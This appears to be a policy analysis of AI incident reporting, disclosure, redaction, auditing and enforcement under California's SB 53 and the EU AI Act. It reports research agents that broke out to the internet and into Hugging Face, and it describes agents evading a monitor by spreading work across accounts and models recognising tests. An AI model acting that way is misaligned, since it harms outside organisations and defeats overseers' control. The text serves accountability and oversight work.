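Arnold and Llerena list the questions a fuller report should answer. OpenAI did eventually answer many of them:

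| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| How did the company find out, and how quickly? | Through an alert 11 days after the agents reached the internet |
| Had anything similar happened before? | Yes, since May |
| How did the models differ from public ones? | They ran without the usual safeguards against hacking |
| What pushed them towards this behaviour? | Tasks that no model had solved, training for persistence and a very large amount of reasoning |
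| Whom did the company warn? | Hugging Face on 20 July, and later the owners of other affected accounts |
| Could it happen again? | OpenAI stopped using the research model and promised stricter isolation and monitoring |

The EU's list is more demanding than California's. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a provider must describe the chain of events and the evidence that its model was involved. The provider must also analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and recommend what the authorities should do.

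Nobody can do all this in a few days, and OpenAI needed more than five weeks from the first alert to its technical report. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest that, if a full report would get in the way of stopping the harm, the company send a short notice first and the details once it has the incident under control. The company should still state in the notice what it doesn't know. Hugging Face did this well on 16 July when it wrote that it had not identified the model and was still checking whether the attackers had reached customers' data.

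The largest gap in OpenAI's account concerns its own decisions. OpenAI doesn't explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such events. METR and Redwood Research couldn't supply this information. According to Mission Local, their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. To learn more about these decisions, a government would need the power to ask follow-up questions.

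### Public reports, confidential reports and the example of aviation

Reporting openly may hurt a company. Arnold and Llerena observe that when reporting is voluntary, the companies that share the most get the most scrutiny. Confidential reports reduce this problem, but other companies learn less from them.

American aviation has had to balance the same interests. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early after a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

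The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA can't punish pilots, and it removes identifying details before it publishes anything. The FAA generally doesn't fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A separate body investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

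A similar arrangement for AI would require a public account when a model harms someone outside the company, and would let developers report near misses confidentially with some protection from penalties. The agents' first unauthorised access to the internet, in May, would have suited a confidential report. SB 53 offers developers confidentiality but no protection from penalties, and it doesn't cover most near misses.

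The comparison has limits because NASA gets reports from so many pilots that removing a name usually hides the author, while the handful of frontier developers would be easy to recognise. Pilots also know that radar or an air traffic controller may have recorded their mistake, so staying silent is risky. States have no equivalent record of what happens inside an AI company. Confidentiality would probably encourage some developers to report near misses, but a legal duty would still be necessary for the rest.

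Confidentiality also makes it harder for defenders to learn from each other. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and advised other companies to have one ready. If it had sent this advice only to a state office, the next company to be attacked might not have seen it.

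Software security already has a workable compromise, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after it is fixed. OpenAI took the first step on 6 July by telling the maker of the internal service about a flaw its agents had used. After an AI incident, the developer could similarly warn affected organisations at once, give the government a full confidential account, and publish the lessons once they would no longer help attackers.

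## Deciding what to withhold

A company that publishes the lessons of an attack has to leave out whatever would help the next attacker. Companies also withhold facts to protect trade secrets and to keep intruders out of their systems. All three reasons can be legitimate, but a company can also use any of them as an excuse to hide something embarrassing.

### Testing a claim of secrecy

For each fact, a company or an official can ask what harm publishing it would do, who needs it anyway, and whether releasing a summary or sharing the fact with a smaller audience would meet that need.

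| Reason for secrecy | Harm that would justify it | Who may need the fact anyway | What might serve instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | A competitor copies something valuable that it didn't already know | Buyers, regulators, people whose work or data the developer used | A range or category for the public, the exact figure for the regulator |
| The developer's own security | An intruder steals a model, or a model evades its monitors | Regulators, outside testers | The results of attacks on the defences, without the method |
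| Knowledge that helps attackers | Someone builds a weapon or breaks into a system more easily than they could with public information | Whoever can fix the weakness | A private warning, then publication after the repair |

A vendor can withhold information as a trade secret only if the harm from disclosing it would come from competitors copying it. Suppose the triage vendor refuses to publish its 17% error rate for children because hospitals would buy another product. The vendor would lose money, but that doesn't justify withholding the rate, because the loss would come from buyers acting on a true and relevant fact, which is the purpose of disclosure. The vendor can withhold its method of training the model, because a competitor could copy it and the hospital doesn't need it.

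Developers deciding what to withhold for security can ask whether a safeguard would still work if an attacker knew about it. Cryptographers have long tried to design systems that stay secure even when the enemy knows everything except the key. If a monitor works only while attackers don't know what it looks for, the developer has good reason to withhold the details, but the regulator should know that the safeguard is fragile.

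The harm from publishing information that helps attackers depends partly on how much it adds to what they could already find. A textbook fact about bacteria adds nothing, while advice on why a particular laboratory step keeps failing might add a lot. Publishing a software flaw does much less harm once the company has repaired it, which it can usually do within weeks, but nobody can issue a repair for a dangerous pathogen.

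The best answer is often tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail about the same fact. Suppose a developer's monitor catches 88% of known violations but misses most cases where an agent spreads its work over several accounts. The public could get the 88% figure and a statement that one known weakness remains. The regulator could also learn what the weakness is and when the developer expects to fix it. Only outside testers bound by confidentiality would get the working method for evading the monitor. The drawback is that fewer people can notice a mistake in the details.

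### Redaction in California and confidentiality in Europe

SB 53 lets a frontier developer redact parts of its published framework and transparency reports when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

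The developer decides for itself what to remove. The law doesn't require it to send the full version to the state, though an investigator could demand it. Most readers can therefore judge a redaction only by the developer's description of it. They learn almost nothing from "Removed to protect trade secrets." A better note would be: "We removed two paragraphs that name the products we use to control access to model weights. They contain no test results and do not affect our thresholds."

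The EU does the opposite, letting officials see nearly everything and the public little. A developer that has to publish a summary of its Model Report can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The AI Act obliges officials to protect the trade secrets and source code that companies give them. Officials must keep what they receive secure and delete it when they no longer need it. Confidentiality gives companies less reason to withhold facts from the regulator, but it relies on an office with few staff to notice problems that thousands of outside readers might have caught.

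### xAI's suit against California

AB 2013, California's law on training data, has no redaction clause. On 29 December 2025, the developer xAI sued to block the law, and it published a limited disclosure the next day.

xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) treats the sources, size and cleaning of its datasets as trade secrets. A rival that learned the sources could acquire the ones it lacked. For example, many developers may train on the websites of courts, but one that also found less obvious collections of legal documents might build a better legal model. xAI argues that the law takes this property without compensation, forces the company to speak, and is too vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or say how detailed a summary must be. It adds that consumers care about how a model performs, so only competitors would benefit.

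California replied that the law requires only factual and commercial information, not trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) compare the required summary to a list of ingredients. They point out that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset because they could inspect it. That example supports giving researchers access to data more than it supports AB 2013, since a summary could have named the dataset without revealing the problem.

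On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's argument too general because the company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. A company that wants secrecy should be able to identify what a competitor would learn, if necessary in a confidential filing to the court.

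xAI came closer on free speech. The order, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), treats the summaries as commercial speech. The state must therefore show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The judge thought a consumer might reasonably want to know whether a model had trained on certain medical data. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this point, because the evidence might show that summaries are of little use to consumers.

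xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of its case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so even a win for California wouldn't end the case.

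Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that if the state accepts the general summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted, xAI will struggle to show that compliance exposes valuable secrets. This defence is awkward for California because accepting vaguer summaries makes the law easier to defend in court but less informative. xAI's position is stronger for models released before the law existed, since their developers had no warning that they would have to describe the data.

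The outcome could also affect safety rules. Sokhansanj warns that if the courts accept xAI's narrow view of when a state can compel factual statements, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would also be open to challenge. SB 53's redaction clause gives it some protection against trade-secret claims, but less against free-speech claims.

### The cryptography disclosure

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide how much to reveal about a much more dangerous kind of secret. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic described their approach in a joint statement:

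| Told to the US government | Told to the public | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses, promptly after discovery; the companies also consulted it on what to publish and when | That the weaknesses exist, pose no immediate threat and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers; that everyone should switch to those standards faster | Which algorithms are weak, the methods of attack and the exact dates of discovery |

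Keeping the methods secret easily passes the test. An attacker who had them might exploit systems that haven't yet been replaced. Banks don't need to know how the attack works to switch to the new standards. Both companies also told the public that they plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended, which helps people judge how urgent it is.

Whether to withhold the names of the algorithms is harder to judge. Publishing them would help a bank with hundreds of systems decide which to replace first, but it would also help attackers choose targets. Other companies' actions may also reveal the names. The timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* shows that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used standard. That gave attackers an obvious place to start looking, whether or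 not it was the right one.

Secrecy also caused confusion. According to an Axios report that interstice (2026) reposted on LessWrong, the companies had been talking privately to the government since the summer. By late November, rumours were spreading that AI had broken encryption. Some concerned a separate Anthropic paper, which turned out to describe an attack with no practical effect on current systems. Elliot Glazer, a critic quoted by thezvi, blamed Anthropic's secrecy for a needless panic. thezvi replies that people like Glazer wrongly assumed there was nothing else to hide. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Glazer's complaint is still partly fair in the case of the harmless paper, which Anthropic could probably have released sooner.

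Anthropic had published such work before. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to delay publication.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that modern cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. The joint statement cites her argument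 in defence of the companies' own testing.

The Trump administration apparently disagreed. Axios reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work, that it was unclear whether all of them did, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the results. Goldwasser's argument is strongest if the companies can protect their findings until defenders have switched. If they can't, an adversary could get an attack from the research years before it would have found one itself.

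Her argument also implies that secrecy is useful only for a limited time. If others will eventually find the same weaknesses, withholding them only gives defenders more time to prepare, and defenders need to know roughly how much. The joint statement sets no date for publishing the details. Meanwhile, the companies could release more of their negative results. More than 20 cryptographers have jointly asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent. This information would help defenders choose which systems to switch to and would probably help attackers much less.

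### Can openness make a race more dangerous?

The joint statement also revealed to every rival that two companies had independently reached a similar level of ability. Some theorists think this kind of information is dangerous in itself, because developers who know how close their rivals are may take more risks.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) sets out the argument with a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity", so a team with an enmity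 of 1 finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A's capability is 0.7 and B's is 0.5. If both know this, B can overtake A by being slightly more than 0.2 less safe. A can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, because then B couldn't win even with no safety. The chance of disaster is then 80%.

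In the model, if each developer knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. A still wins, with a safety level of 0.35 and a 65% chance of disaster. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5.

| What the developers know | Risk in a close race (0.7 against 0.5) | Risk in an uneven race (0.9 against 0.2) | Average risk over all possible pairs |
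|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only their own | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| Both | 80% | 30% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the table, the danger is lowest when teams know neither. But real developers test their own models, so they already know their own capabilities. A disclosure rule would let them know each other's too, which moves them from the second row to the third. This makes the close race more dangerous and the uneven race safer, and leaves the average danger unchanged.

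Whether sharing capabilities raises or lowers the average risk depends on the model's assumptions. If enmity is 0.5, sharing lowers it from 56% to 42%. If enmity is 1 but capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill matters more than cutting corners, sharing raises it from 33% to 42%. The model therefore doesn't support a general rule against revealing capabilities.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found a similarly mixed result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, the team that is ahead doesn't always win. How much a small lead improves a team's chances depends on how "decisive" the race is, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities makes teams compete less fiercely if they turn out to be unevenly matched, and harder if they turn out to be close.

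Both models leave out much of what disclosure is for, because they include no regulator who could stop a reckless developer and no customers who could leave it. They also assume that secrecy is possible, but once a company releases an AI system, its rivals can test it. The racing argument therefore applies mainly to unreleased systems. It is a reason to tell a regulator, but not the public, exactly how far a company's internal systems are ahead of its released ones.

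### Capabilities and safeguards

The argument is also much weaker against disclosing safeguards. Suppose A and B both promise a safety level of 0.9. If both keep the promise, A still wins, and the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 10%. But B could secretly cut its safety to 0.6, win the race and raise the risk to 40%. Openness about safeguards can reduce this danger, because a developer that sees its rival keeping the promise has less reason to cut its own safety, provided it can trust what the rival discloses.

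Attackers also read what developers publish about safeguards, so developers should separate information about how well a safeguard works from information about how to defeat it. They can usually publish which dangers a safeguard covers, how often it failed in tests and what would make them strengthen it. They should share the exact phrases that trigger a filter, or the prompts that got past it, only with people who can help repair it.

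Disclosing a safeguard can also reveal a capability. If a developer announces special protection against its model designing viruses, rivals may infer that the model can design them. The developer could describe the protection publicly and give the regulator the test scores that prompted it. The joint statement on cryptography takes roughly this approach. Both companies announced that they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, but they published no figures on how well these safeguards work. Officials could ask for the figures in confidence, since they could judge from a failure rate whether the models are safe to release, and the rate would not reveal how to break the encryption.

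## Checking that disclosures are true

A regulator that receives a failure rate confidentially still has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with hacking. The developer may be lying, or it may have picked easy requests, changed the model after the test, or run the test five times and reported the best result. Outsiders can discover some of these problems themselves, but they will learn of others only if the company opens its records or an employee speaks up.

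| Means of checking | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing published documents | Contradictions, broken promises, missing facts | False statements that agree with each other |
| Repeating tests on the public product | Inflated scores, changes since the report | Rare behaviour, unreleased models, tests the developer discarded |
| Access to the model's internals | Abilities hidden behind refusals, some hidden goals | How the company made its decisions |
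| Access to the company's records | Selective reporting, weak test methods | Anything nobody wrote down |
| An audit of the whole company | Safety rules that staff ignore, poor security, risky internal use | Later changes and, for now, skilful deception |
| A regulator's demand | Whatever officials know to ask about | Whatever they don't |
| An insider's report | Facts the company is hiding | Whatever the insider didn't see |

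### Comparing documents: the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Anyone can compare a company's documents without its permission. A reader might find a score that changed between two reports, or a promised safeguard that is missing from the system card. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, used this method to accuse OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks.

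The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels and defines "High" in cybersecurity as an ability that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

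In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the framework calls for extra safeguards when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

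OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report it released with the model.

| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
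|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cybersecurity risk | High cybersecurity risk together with long-range autonomy |
| Did the model qualify? | Yes, because OpenAI itself treated it as High | No, according to indirect tests and OpenAI's own experts |
| What the state would have to prove | That the safeguards were missing | That they were missing and that the model had long-range autonomy |

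The extra item in the last row could decide a case. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet on its reading the state would have to prove that the model has it. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI can't show the model lacks this autonomy either, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led international rankings for completing tasks by itself.

OpenAI followed its test results when it took precautions over hacking but not over autonomy, though the doubts about each were similar. The model reached the hacking thresholds, and OpenAI says the model did not show long-range autonomy in the indirect tests.

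The group's better argument is that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. A company that interprets its promise only after testing a model can choose the interpretation that the model satisfies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode went further, saying the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty appears to have become public. A prosecutor would have a difficult case because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a promise has two plausible readings, the company can say it honestly relied on the less demanding one.

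A framework could avoid the problem with wording like this (the test and the figures are invented):

> We will apply the safeguards in section 4 before we release any model that we treat as High in cybersecurity, unless it completes fewer than 20% of the day-long tasks in our autonomy test. If we have not run the test, we will apply the safeguards.

An official could check this promise with a test score and a list of safeguards. But companies can easily break promises that are this easy to check, and the company may respond by promising less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor. Companies can adopt whatever voluntary plan they like and change it when they need to, as long as they follow it and are honest about it.

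### Repeating tests through public access

Documents that agree with each other can still be false, so the next step is to test the product. Testers have what researchers call black-box access if they can send the model inputs and see its outputs but can't look inside it.

Suppose an outsider sends the developer's model 300 requests for help with hacking, and it answers 12 of them. If the model refused 99% of such requests, as the developer claims, it would answer about three. The chance of it answering 12 or more would be less than one in 10,000, so luck is a poor explanation. But the outsider's requests may have been harder to refuse than the developer's, and the outsider can't check this unless the developer has published its requests or at least a random sample of them.

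*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. Auditors can repeat black-box tests easily, they don't need to understand how the model works, and they get evidence about the particular system being audited. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for today's frontier models, because a model may recognise a test, and a company that knows which account belongs to the auditor could give that account a different version.

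Public access also covers only public models, so nobody outside OpenAI could have used it to examine the research model that broke into Hugging Face. A few hundred requests will rarely reveal behaviour that appears once in 100,000 conversations or only after a secret phrase.

### Looking inside the model and the records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes two deeper kinds of access. One of them, white-box access, covers the model's weights and internal activity. It lets auditors attack the model more effectively, study how it produces its answers and train it further.

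A model's refusals can hide a dangerous ability. An auditor with the weights can remove the refusals through further training and measure which dangerous abilities someone who stole the model could use.

The other kind is outside-the-box access, which covers the developer's code, data, test methods and internal results. It helps auditors find out how the developer arrived at a number. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, but the real rate is 98%, so the model gives twice as many dangerous answers as claimed. In a test of 300 requests, the model has about a 15% chance of scoring 99% or better by luck. If the developer runs the test five times with new requests each time, the chance of at least one such score rises to about 55%. A developer that publishes only its best run will therefore mislead readers more often than not, even though the published result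 is real. Auditors could detect this from the records of the other four runs.

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors must disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Outside experts who report that they "found no serious problems" may have spent two days with a chat window or two months with the model's weights and test records, and their report deserves far more trust in the second case.

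Deeper access makes leaks more likely, because more people can reach the weights or the records. But Casper and colleagues think developers can provide such access with little security risk. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing the most sensitive material only on the company's premises, to a few members of the audit team who have signed strict confidentiality agreements.

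### Auditing the company

Even an auditor who understands a model perfectly may not know whether the company keeps it secure, or whether managers listen when a safety team objects. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. Such an auditor could ask why OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June, which neither OpenAI's report nor the outside investigation explained.

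Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that he launched in January 2026. Fortune (2026) sums up its idea as stopping AI companies from grading their own homework. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
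|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and reports mainly on a particular system | The best current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's word, and considers risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| 3 and 4 | Takes much less for granted; at level 4, can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet technically or organisationally possible |

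The last row implies that no audit available today could rule out deception by a company that worked hard at it. Audits at the first two levels are still useful for finding more ordinary faults, such as a test that staff ran badly or a rule that nobody follows.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues say that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company may change the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after GPT-6 Astra, so the yearly report that Illinois will require could describe a model several versions old. What the report says about the company's security and management would stay accurate for longer.

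### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that chooses its own auditor can replace a strict one with a milder one. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. They propose several protections:

- Auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine.
- Standard contract terms make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor.
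- People wait for a period before they move between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction.
- A nonprofit body with government backing sets standards for auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises financial auditors in the United States.

They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. One option would be a common fund that every developer pays into, as long as someone other than the developers assigns the auditors.

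The proposal's backers have interests too. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI products, which would probably get more business if audits became normal. The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but an auditor with the same donors would have to declare them under the first rule above.

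Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start without a common standard. The companies could also pick auditors before anyone has defined what makes an auditor independent. Officials and customers can judge the first reports by how much access the auditor had, who decided the scope, and whether the auditor could publish without the company's approval.

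### What the AI Office can demand

Unlike an auditor, whose access depends on a contract, a regulator can require a developer to provide information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that until 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office could engage with providers of general-purpose models only informally. The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month.

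Sources disagree about the date of the EU's information requests to AI companies. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better, because Borak (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman about the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September but did not name the recipients.

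The requests covered safety and security as well as the missing training-data summaries. Nemko Digital reports that the Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give to outside evaluators, and what they did about the evaluators' recommendations. A company that commissions tests only for show would struggle to answer the last question.

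OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the AI Office had first looked at documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily about their hacking incidents and found them insufficient.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies need not answer a simple request about certain AI systems, but under Article 91 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models "shall supply" what the European Commission asks for. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading.

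If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself and demand corrective measures. In serious cases, the European Commission can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The Commission prefers to start with informal talks on compliance, which it calls a "first tool of choice" and says it will keep using.

Officials can use their power to request information only when they know what to ask about. For example, they could not have requested records of agents posting on a disused German wiki before they had heard of the wiki. Testing models directly would make officials less dependent on the companies' answers, and the Commission is building its own secure test environments for this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But officials need access to the models first. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*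 reports that it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos, following American export control orders.

The AI Office is also small for the job. It had around 125 staff in October, which Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who criticised the EU's response to the Hugging Face break-in, considers far too few. That number includes some of the 38 people whose hiring AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described in July.

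Benifei and three colleagues say that current rules don't apply to research and testing, which is when the summer's break-ins happened. A Commission spokesman replied that the Act covers testing if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. A company that doesn't want to answer questions about its internal tests might ask a court to settle the dispute.

### Fines in Europe and California

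Under Article 101, as published by the European Commission, a company that ignores the AI Office, misleads it or refuses it access to a model risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to publish a proper summary of its training data. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

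A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is 3% of its turnover. For any developer with a turnover below €500 million, the fixed limit of €15 million applies instead because it is higher. For developer B from the earlier example, €15 million would be about a fifth of yearly revenue, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

California can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Several violations could cost more, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents. But a large developer that compared only the penalties would have much more reason to answer EU regulators carefully than California's.

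The size of the fine matters less if the regulator is unlikely to find the breach. Suppose a company could save $5 million by skipping a safeguard and has a 2% chance of being caught. It expects to lose $20,000 if the penalty is $1 million, and €12 million if the fine is €600 million. Europe's heavier fines can partly make up for weak checking, but California would need to find many more breaches and count each one separately.

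### What insiders can reveal

Employees may know about a discarded test result or a warning managers ignored that outsiders wouldn't think to ask about. They can be mistaken or see only part of a decision, so an official should treat their reports as a reason to request records. Employees are more likely to come forward if they can keep their jobs.

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report. An engineer outside the safety team who reports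 the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower protections.

In the EU, people who work with a provider or deployer can report it anonymously through the AI Act Whistleblower Tool. The European Commission doesn't offer the same anonymity in its complaints channel for companies that build on a model. This may discourage a small company from complaining about a developer it depends on.

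These protections can be hard to apply when the two sides disagree about why someone lost their job. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is an example. The Associated Press reported that on 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", citing an internal investigation. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

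The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company may have a legitimate reason to control what employees share with an evaluator, especially security details. But if the rule is vague, employees have to guess what they may share, and cautious ones will share less. The evaluator then learns less, even if the company didn't intend that.

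SB 53 may not protect an employee who reports a danger only to METR, because METR isn't among the recipients the law lists. Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing with each evaluator which subjects staff may discuss freely. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to interview staff, but these interviews will be much less useful if employees think they could lose their jobs for answering honestly.

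### Can SB 53 work without a verifier?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement must depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so the state will probably act only in fairly egregious cases. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute fits this description because a private group noticed the possible breach by reading public documents.

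ARI also complains that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a company's commitments and does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. ARI quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others gives a more hopeful view, in which California can make the law effective through early decisions, such as how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be and how officials sort information about incidents.

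The two positions conflict less than they seem to. ARI was judging SB 53 as a model for a federal law, which Congress might take years to amend, while California's legislature can revise its own law in any session. More detailed frameworks would have made the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute much easier to resolve, but someone would still have to do the checking. "Trust but verify" depends on government checks, yet SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to test a model or inspect a developer's records. ARI has the stronger argument on this point. It had pointed to bills in Illinois and Michigan that would require outside audits, and Illinois has since passed such a law.

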